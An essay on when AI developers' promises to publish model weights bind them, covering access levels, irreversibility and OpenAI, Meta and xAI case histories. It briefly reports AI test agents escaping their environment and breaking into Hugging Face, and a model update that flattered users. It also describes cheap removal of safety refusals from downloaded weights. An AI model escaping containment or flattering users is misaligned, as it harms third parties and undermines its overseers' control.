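# When Promises of Open Release Should Bind AI Developers, and When Hazards Justify Withdrawing Them

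## Open weights, promises to release them, and why release cannot be undone

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have released models this way, though OpenAI, like Google, keeps its most capable systems on private servers and sells access to them. Some developers have promised to release models they had not yet finished, and some of these developers later withheld the weights, often citing safety. By then, other people may have based products or research plans on the promise, and the model may have turned out more dangerous than its developer expected.

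### What weights are, and what a copy of them allows

A large language model is essentially a collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and much of what the model can do depends on their final values. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude through an app never receives these numbers. The request goes to the company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer, and the company can log the exchange, block it or close the account.

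A person who has downloaded a model's weights can use them without anyone's consent. They can run the model on their own machines, without an internet connection, on medical or legal records that must not leave the building. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, to improve it in a minority language or teach it the format of a doctor's notes. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but the company sets the terms and can end the service. Researchers can inspect the model's internal states while it runs, which a web service does not show. Some work on interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model arrives at its output, requires this access. Anyone with a copy can also compress the model, merge it with others, build it into an automated agent, remove its refusals and pass the result on.

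In July 2026 the difference had practical consequences for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. An attacker using an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some of its internal datasets and credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the safety guardrails on those services blocked the requests, so staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

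Only well-resourced groups have the computers and skill to run and retrain the largest models themselves, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. Everyone else has to rent these models from a hosting company, though with open weights there can be several hosts to choose from.

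### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source", but the term has an older and stricter meaning. The free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, as Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, held that users should be free to run, study and change a program, and to pass on both the original and their changed versions. These freedoms require the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Weights are a poor substitute because no one wrote them or can read through them to find out why a model behaves as it does.

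The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, therefore asks for more. To meet its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a developer must publish the parameters, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and all the training data it may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. Some people object to this exception and want all the data published. When volunteers checked existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

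Licence terms can further limit what people may do with released weights. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone with the hardware can run Meta's Llama 4, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta, and the published terms have withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people and firms based in the European Union. A developer that promises "open source" and then publishes only the weights, on terms like these, has at most partly kept its promise.

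### Levels of access

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish seven levels between a wholly private model and a wholly public one. The first three columns of the table give their levels and examples, except OLMo, which comes from the Open Source Initiative's list. The fourth column is based on the powers that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes to a developer who hosts a model: monitoring and rate-limiting use, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model.

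| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Monitor, update, block users, shut down |
| Access through an API, a channel for other programs | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The same |
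| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model with their own examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, and screen the examples |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | None of this, for any downloaded copy |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience) | None of this |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | Study and reuse everything, for any purpose | OLMo (AI2) | None of this |

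The critical boundary is between API fine-tuning and open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five changes at that boundary: more people have access, they can customise the model more deeply, they can run it locally, and the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. All five happen because users have the weights themselves, so a developer cannot fully provide the first three and still keep the ability to withdraw access and monitor use.

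A developer can give people some access to a model before, or instead of, publishing its full weights. Under controlled access, it admits vetted researchers on conditions. In a staged release, it gradually gives more people access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also considers splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's server, but notes that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small.

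### Why a promise can be withdrawn and a release cannot

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. A developer can also shut off a hosted model entirely in a day. On June 12, 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the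 law firm Greenberg Traurig.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people who had already downloaded the model put it back online on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. Takedowns do much less to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. Licences make recall harder still, because the common open-source ones grant a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and redistribute, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Even if a court let a developer revoke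 such a licence, the developer could enforce the ruling only against people it could find.

Misuse of openly released models is hard to detect. A host sees every request, but a developer that releases weights cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Researchers have tried to make a model's output traceable by adding hidden marks, but users can switch off marks that depend on the software generating the text. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, but concede that these do not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring. A developer that mistakenly releases a dangerous model may therefore never find out.

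A developer can take back a promise to publish at any time before it uploads the weights. Doing so would hurt its reputation and perhaps have legal consequences, but nothing physically prevents it. A developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later, whereas one that publishes a seriously harmful model cannot undo the release. That difference favours a delay when the evidence is unclear. Z.ai acted on this reasoning in August 2026, when it launched GLM-5.3 as a service and scheduled the release of the weights for roughly two weeks later, after safety tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, report that the weights were released once the tests were complete.

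The argument from irreversibility has limits. Late publication does not repair all the harm done by withholding weights. A start-up that designed its product around the promised weights may have closed by the time they arrive. Committing resources on the strength of a pledge in this way is called reliance. Release was also just as irreversible when the developer made the promise, so irreversibility is a reason to look hard before publishing, but it cannot excuse a withdrawal by itself. The developer has to point to something it has learned since, about the model or about the world. Otherwise developers could use the same excuse to escape any promise of release, including when a model has become too valuable to give away. Withdrawing for private advantage while citing another reason, such as safety, is an opportunistic reversal.

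### Four things people call a commitment to openness

Whether a developer has broken its word depends on what it said, and people use "commitment" for at least four different things.

The weakest commitment to open release is a statement of intent. For example, a company might write, "We hope to share our strongest models with researchers everywhere." Readers learn what the company currently wants but get no assurance that it will release the models. If it changes course, it disappoints them without breaking a promise.

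An openness pledge is a public statement that its maker will make something freely available or will not enforce its rights over it. For example, an AI developer might pledge, "We will publish the weights of our next model within six months of its launch." Real statements often fall between intent and pledge. Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 that it planned to release the full weights of Kimi K3 by July 27. The word "planned" expresses intent, but the company had unveiled the model on July 17, and a fixed date ten days after a product launch sounds a lot like a pledge. A hosting firm could reasonably have begun to set aside servers.

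A licence covers a model that people can already download, with terms such as "You may use, copy, modify and redistribute these weights for any purpose, free of charge." It is the firmest of the four, partly because it has legal force and partly because people already have copies. Its legal force is less settled than it looks, since the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers model parameters. A licence on one model also does not oblige the developer to release the next. Five open releases in a row are evidence that the developer will probably release the sixth, but that is weaker than a promise.

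A funder can also make release a condition of a grant: "The recipient shall publish the weights of any model trained with this grant within ninety days of completing it." The funder writes the terms and can stop the money, insist that the developer comply, or waive the condition. The researchers waiting for the weights are usually not parties to the agreement.

### Why people want open weights, and why some fear them

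The case for openness rests mainly on research, competition and independence. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most academics can only study models that others have built, and having the weights lets them check a developer's claims instead of taking them on trust. The US telecommunications agency NTIA added in its 2024 report on open models that they spread control of the market beyond a few large developers and let people use AI without sending their data to a third party. Customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 had a new reason to care about independence.

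Developers have their own business reasons to release weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other firms run the model, giving it more influence than Moonshot could achieve with its own hardware. A promise made for a business reason like this is sincere enough, but the reason can disappear.

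The fear is mostly of misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and hosts add filters that check inputs and outputs. A person with the weights can leave the filters off and remove the trained refusals with a little more work. Casper and colleagues report that outside teams defeated the most tamper-resistant methods with several hundred steps of further training. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, though a user can still supply the missing knowledge, for instance by giving the model a textbook. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, people with no skill can download it.

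People disagree about how much harm a release causes, which depends on the model and on what people could already do without it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was responding to the launch of GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, weeks after OpenAI's own test agents had escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face.

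One approach is to decide each release on the evidence available at the time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context rather than ideology or precedent. Applied strictly, this would treat a developer that had promised to release its weights the same as one that had promised nothing. People who acted on the promise would find that hard to accept, and companies could gain goodwill from promises they didn't have to keep. Requiring developers to keep every promise regardless of test results is no better, because it would oblige a developer to release a model even if it had good reason to think the model catastrophic.

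Those positions leave two questions open. The first is when a promise to publish weights binds the developer, so that withdrawing it wrongs somebody. The second is which hazards may free the developer from that promise, on what evidence, and in whose judgement, given that the developer usually holds most of the evidence and may profit from keeping the weights private.

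## What AI developers promised about openness and what they then did

OpenAI, Meta and xAI have each publicly favoured open AI, and each has kept its strongest models private. Sometimes this broke a promise, as critics often say, but much of what the companies said was only a statement of intent, and nearly every real pledge covered a single named model.

### OpenAI's founding statements

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. The founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, stated that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". The statement about patents is an openness pledge, while the one about publishing is a statement of intent, since a laboratory can encourage its staff to publish and still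 withhold a particular result. The announcement did not mention model weights.

The certificate of incorporation, from the same week, was worded just as cautiously. It states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" and "when applicable" each leave the company room to keep some technology private.

Altman went much further when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk for the launch, saying, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." That pledge has no exceptions and is the best evidence for people who say OpenAI broke its word. It was also a spoken remark about a laboratory that had not yet built anything. Someone who had read the formal documents would have expected less openness than someone who had read only the interview.

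The founders already meant something narrower in private. On January 2, 2016, Musk and his colleagues discussed a blog essay warning that open-sourcing everything could help a careless group build a dangerous AI first. Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

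OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024, days after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding mission. The email supports OpenAI's point that Musk knew the openness might not last. It helps OpenAI less with everyone else, who could not read it until eight years later. Researchers who joined because the laboratory was open were relying on a policy that its founders expected to drop eventually.

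OpenAI gave the public a similar warning in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of the principles the company would follow. It wrote that it then published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". After that, nobody could reasonably treat the company's publishing habits as an assurance. But the warning covered only safety and security, and when OpenAI began to close its models it also gave commercial reasons.

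### GPT-2 and the staged release

The Charter was first tested ten months after its publication, on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from eight million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening passage in plausible prose. OpenAI withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters, called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, and said it would publicly discuss the strategy again in six months.

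OpenAI then released larger versions in steps: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers on the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

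OpenAI had never promised to publish GPT-2, so the delay broke no pledge, but it departed from the company's usual practice, and many researchers complained. In August, two recent master's graduates from Brown University published a copy of the full model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. After that, OpenAI's withholding protected the public from very little. The delay did give researchers some months to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI published the full weights within nine months, after no evidence of harm had appeared.

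### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI did not do the same with its next model, GPT-3, which it described in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, and outsiders could use it only through an API. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research, that few organisations could run so large a model themselves, and that hosting the model let the company respond to misuse. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company the year before.

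OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training method and data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that month that the company had been "wrong" to be open earlier, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

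OpenAI still published the weights of some smaller tools in these years, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it kept its strongest language models closed, so Altman's 2015 remark that everything would be available to everyone was no longer true. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its written commitments. It had said that it would "seek to" open its technology, and it could argue that it had done so where it judged this suitable. However, its reasons for withholding models were a mixture of safety and business, and the Charter had led readers to expect only safety reasons.

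### The delayed open-weight model

On January 31, 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new policy was not its highest priority. That was a statement of opinion, but on March 31 he announced that OpenAI was "excited to release a powerful new open-weight language model" in "the coming months".

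Altman's statement comes close to a pledge because it concerned a specific product and gave a rough date. He also said that OpenAI would first evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, and would do extra work because other people would modify the model after release. He did not say which test results would stop the release.

OpenAI postponed the model's release twice. On June 10, Altman moved it from June to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. On July 11, he postponed a launch planned for the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", noting that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." He did not know how long the tests and review would take.

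OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, twenty-five days after the second postponement. Both came under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows commercial use. During the delay, OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model to see how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also removed hazardous material from the training data, using the same filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had used for GPT-4o.

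The July 2025 delay is the easiest to believe of the safety delays in this record, because OpenAI announced it before the release date, tied it to specific work, and published the weights when the work was done. The first delay had nothing to do with safety, and Altman did not claim that it had. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two more open-weight models, which sort content according to a written safety policy, but it kept its flagship models closed.

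### Meta's commitment to open source

Meta had a better claim than OpenAI to be the champion of open models. It launched the Llama family in February 2023 and released the weights for several generations of models. On July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg posted an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in which he wrote, "Meta is committed to open source AI."

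The sentence sounds like a promise, but it names no model or date and leaves open whether Meta would publish everything or only some things. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would not open-source a model if its capabilities changed in kind and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible. The essay is therefore a statement of intent, and someone who read only the essay would not have known that Zuckerberg had publicly reserved the right to make exceptions.

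Zuckerberg said openness suited Meta because it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system and because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". These were good reasons to believe him in 2024, but they also meant the commitment might weaken if Meta began to sell access.

But a year later, in a letter of July 30, 2025 on "personal superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that serves individuals, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A company spokesperson told reporters that Meta's position was unchanged, and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models and expected to train a mix of open and closed ones. By then Meta was already holding back Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which developers had expected it to release. Meta had previewed the model in April 2025 while still training it,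 and moved to a new family of models without publishing Behemoth's weights.

### The closed launch of Muse Spark

Meta named that new family Muse and launched the first model in it, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. It was a closed model, available in Meta's assistant and, to a few partners, through an API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which anyone could buy access to.

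News outlets differed on Meta's plans for opening the Muse family. Fortune reported that Meta wrote in a blog post that it "hopes" to open-source future versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said on Threads that the family would include new open source models. Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*, reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Axios readers could have begun to plan around an open Muse Spark, while Fortune readers had only a hope about versions that did not exist yet. Because Meta itself wrote only that it "hopes" to open-source future versions, this was a statement of intent.

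### Where the biological-risk explanation came from

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training" and singled out biological risk, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. The quoted words describe a test result, and Telecomlive's summary of his remarks gives that result as the reason Meta kept the model closed. It is now common to read that Meta did so because tests showed the model could help people make biological weapons.

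Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast episode published on May 13, was billed as the first time Wang had spoken about the model. The interview probably took place more than a month after the launch.

Meta's own documents confirm the test result. Its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), placed the model within safe margins "given its deployment context", meaning a service Meta ran itself. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, the company could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and it classed that risk as high. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent malicious users and monitor suspicious behaviour over time. With these safeguards in place, Meta judged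 the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and cleared Muse Spark for release in the Meta AI assistant.

These safeguards make Wang's explanation plausible, because an open release would have lost most of them.

Other evidence weakens the safety argument for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the hardest steps in an attack. On the chemical tests, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model scored 53.3. On the biological tests, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the same open model scored 56.3, and both scored 92.0 on operational execution. If a model that anyone can download was already about as capable, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have added less danger than the "high" rating suggests. Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model private, since it had just rebuilt its AI division at great expense to catch up with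 its rivals. The risk finding was real, but the public evidence does not show how much it influenced the decision.

### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

On August 10, 2026, Meta changed direction again. In the letter *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that AI is safest when many people have it. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He was also much calmer about biological weapons than Wang had been. He thought the risk called for humility because there were few precedents to judge it by, and that governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials.

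The promise in the letter was "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". "Will" makes it a pledge, but "some" and "soon" let Meta choose which models to release and when. Meta could claim to have kept the promise that same day, because it also released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained to imitate Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the smaller model's size as 30 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0.

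The more specific promise reached the public through the press. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and called it Meta's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described a "promise" to do this "in the next few weeks". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reported a plan to open only "a version of" Muse Spark in the coming weeks. This still counts as a pledge because all three accounts concern an existing model and two give a rough date.

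Nolan also listed reasons Meta might have had for the change. Its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness would set it apart, reassure investors and strengthen its case for government support.

Meta kept its promise late, releasing the weights on October 15, more than nine weeks after the announcement (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The name had changed, but the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it was the promised model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the open release and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. The model card contained detailed results,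 but the full evaluation report was not yet out when people began downloading the weights.

By then, two things had reduced the value of the promise. First, Meta published the model under its own licence, which let "many developers" use it free of charge but set commercial limits. Those terms were less open than the "open source" of Zuckerberg's letter or the Apache licence on Glimmer. Chen (2026) mentions the conditions in its headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Second, the model was no longer Meta's latest, since Meta had already built Muse Spark 1.3 and had launched a stronger model three days before the open release.

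### Muse Wonder

Meta introduced that stronger model, Muse Wonder, on October 12 (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Wonder and a larger variant were Meta's most capable models to date, and customers could use them only through Meta's API and its coding service. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance, of which only security is a safety reason.

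Meta broke no pledge here, because Zuckerberg had promised "some" open models. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* describes an interview around the launch of Meta's personal agent in which he repeated the point, saying, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." He criticized rivals for training advanced models without releasing them at all, and that criticism doesn't apply to a model people can use through an API.

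Meta's conduct matched Zuckerberg's 2024 essay less well, though the essay was only a statement of intent. Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them. By October 2026 Meta was offering its best model through an API and reserving the larger variant for subscribers, so the reason he had given for trusting Meta's commitment no longer held.

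### xAI's dated promises

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and in 2023 founded his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI over its closed models, among other things, and on March 11 he announced on X, "This week, @xAI will open source Grok." xAI met that deadline on Sunday, March 17, when it published the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model had 314 billion parameters and had not been tuned for conversation, and xAI did not publish the training data.

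At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said xAI would open-source each version of Grok once the next one was fully out. Grok 2 would be released when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. Because xAI itself would judge when Grok 3 was stable, outsiders could not tell when the company was late. By July it had launched Grok 4, and Grok 2 was still closed.

On August 6, 2025, the day after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Musk wrote that it was "high time" to open-source Grok 2 and that xAI would do it the next week. He attributed the wait to the company "fighting fires" and working through the night. xAI released the weights on August 23, about a week late. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as xAI's best of the previous year. Its licence was narrower than Grok-1's and prohibited using the model to train other AI models, except by fine-tuning Grok 2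 itself.

In the same announcement, Musk promised that Grok 3 would be open source "in about 6 months", which meant late February 2026. xAI appears to have missed that date. Musk gave no safety reason for any of these delays, so the question of whether such a reason was sincere doesn't arise.

Musk's promises were firmer than OpenAI's and Meta's general statements, and they had timelines that people could check. Under his rule, xAI would give away only models it had already replaced, so keeping the promise would cost it little in lost sales. That makes the Grok 3 delay harder to excuse.

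### The statements compared

The table groups the main statements by kind, and "pledge" covers any assurance about a model or about everything a company makes, however vague the date. None of the forward-looking statements was a licence or a condition of a grant, so the companies could reinterpret them. Five of the seven pledges were followed by release, but only Grok-1 and gpt-oss were released within the time first announced, and gpt-oss only because "the coming months" was so vague. The companies' reputations for openness rested largely on the five statements of intent, which did not promise any particular release. The exception is Altman's 2015 remark, which was as strong as its reputation. None of the seven pledges specified a hazard that would allow the company to withhold the weights.

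| Company and date | What it said | Kind | What followed, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" | Intent | Open at first; main language models closed from 2020, for revenue, cost and misuse |
| OpenAI, December 2015 | "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone" (Altman, interview) | Pledge | Not kept; same reasons |
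| OpenAI, April 2018 | Safety and security will reduce publishing | Intent, with a warning | Publishing fell, partly for commercial reasons |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Full GPT-2 withheld for now | No promise to release | Released in stages by November 2019; delayed over misuse |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Open-weight model "in the coming months" | Pledge | gpt-oss released August 5, 2025; delayed for research, then safety tests |
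| Meta, July 2024 | "Meta is committed to open source AI" | Intent | Llama 4 weights released in 2025; Muse Spark closed in 2026 |
| Meta, July 2025 | "Careful about what we choose to open source" | Intent | A mix of open and closed models |
| Meta, April 2026 | Hopes to open later versions of Muse Spark, which was closed at launch | Intent | Version 1.2 opened in October; Wang cited biological risk for the closed launch |
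| Meta, August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 weights within weeks, as the press reported | Pledge | Released October 15, after nine weeks, with commercial limits |
| Meta, October 2026 | Muse Wonder launched closed | No promise to release | Still closed; security and performance |
| xAI, March 2024 | Grok open source "this week" | Pledge | Grok-1 released on time |
| xAI, February 2025 | Grok 2 once Grok 3 is stable, probably within a few months | Pledge, with a condition | Released August 23, 2025, after Grok 4 |
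| xAI, August 6, 2025 | Grok 2 next week | Pledge | About a week late; staff overworked |
| xAI, August 23, 2025 | Grok 3 "in about 6 months" | Pledge | Apparently missed; no reason given |

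## What makes a promise of open release binding

xAI appears to have missed its own date for publishing Grok 3, and it gave no reason. Whether it wronged anyone, or only disappointed them, depends on why promises bind at all. Philosophers explain this in four main ways: by the assurance a promise gives, by the reliance it invites, by the social practice of promising, or by a power people have to bind themselves. They usually picture one person making a promise to another, who hears and accepts it. A pledge to publish weights goes from a company to everybody, including people who have not yet thought of a use for the model.

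### Assurance

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on the duty not to manipulate other people unfairly. Someone who makes a promise deliberately leads another person to expect something that person wants to be sure of, and both of them know this. Breaking the promise is much like deceiving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Scanlon's principle requires the promisor to do the promised thing unless the other person consents to its not being done or there is some "special justification". The promise binds even if the other person has lost nothing, as long as they reasonably believed it.

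A dated pledge to publish a named model meets these conditions for readers who want the weights, because the company makes the pledge to get them to count on the release, and they can see that. A statement of intent does not meet them. If a company withholds weights it has pledged, without special justification, it wrongs the researchers and firms who wanted the assurance and believed it, even if they spent nothing. It does not wrong people who never heard of the pledge or who would rather the model stayed private.

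Companies that have often broken their promises pose a difficulty. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If nobody expects the pal to keep it, there seems to be no duty to do so. By the same logic, a developer's duty to publish on time would weaken with every date it missed, which is backwards.

Critics also say Scanlon's account is circular. Readers have good reason to expect the weights because the company has a duty to publish them, but it has that duty only because readers expect the weights. Readers might have another reason to expect them, such as the company's business interest in release, but people most need a promise when that interest has gone.

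### Reliance

Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to plan around what the promisor will do. The encyclopedia classes her account as one on which breaking a promise wrongs someone only if that person suffers a loss. A company that withholds promised weights would therefore wrong a hosting firm that reserved servers for the model and a doctoral student who designed a thesis around it. The company would probably wrong nobody if it withdrew the pledge an hour after making it.

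This works well for a promise to a crowd, because it separates people with a serious complaint from people with a slight one and roughly measures what each has lost. But it lets companies off too easily. A researcher who believed the pledge but did nothing in response still seems to have some complaint. A company could also gain goodwill without owing anyone anything by making pledges too vague to plan around. Zuckerberg's August 2026 promise to release "some open source models soon" was almost that vague.

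### Practice

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that promises make no sense outside a human convention. People keep their word at first because each of them gains when everyone does, and moral approval of promise-keeping develops later. John Rawls derived the duty from the convention itself. In his account, the central rule of the practice is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless "certain excusing conditions" hold. Fairness requires people to do their part in a just practice if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Someone who makes a promise gains from being believed, so breaking it means free-riding on other people's honesty.

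OpenAI's founders accepted that benefit knowingly, since Sutskever's 2016 email valued openness as a way to recruit while expecting it to end.

On the practice account, a broken pledge wrongs everyone who depends on the practice of promising. Scanlon objected that a broken promise mainly wrongs the person who received it. The objection has less force against a public pledge, because when one leading laboratory breaks its word, people trust other laboratories' pledges less, even honest ones. Still, a start-up that built on the promised model has a stronger complaint than a rival laboratory does, and the practice account cannot explain why.

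Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied to Scanlon that the practice of promising explains why there is a duty, while the disappointed expectations explain why breaking it wrongs particular people. Their view also breaks the circle, since readers can trust a pledge because the practice exists. For promises to the public, this is the most convincing of the expectation-based views, but it needs a practice with settled rules. Everyone knows that illness excuses a missed lunch, but AI developers and the public have no shared understanding of what excuses a missed release. Companies have cited safety, competition and overwork.

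### The power to bind oneself

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promise creates a duty directly. People can impose duties on themselves by acts intended to do so, and they have this power because it is valuable to them in letting them cooperate with others who need to depend on them. A promise gives the promisor a reason to do the promised thing and also a reason to disregard most of the reasons against it, which Raz called an exclusionary reason. A developer that has promised to publish a model should not weigh the promise against the revenue it could earn by keeping the model private, because in promising it agreed to disregard that revenue.

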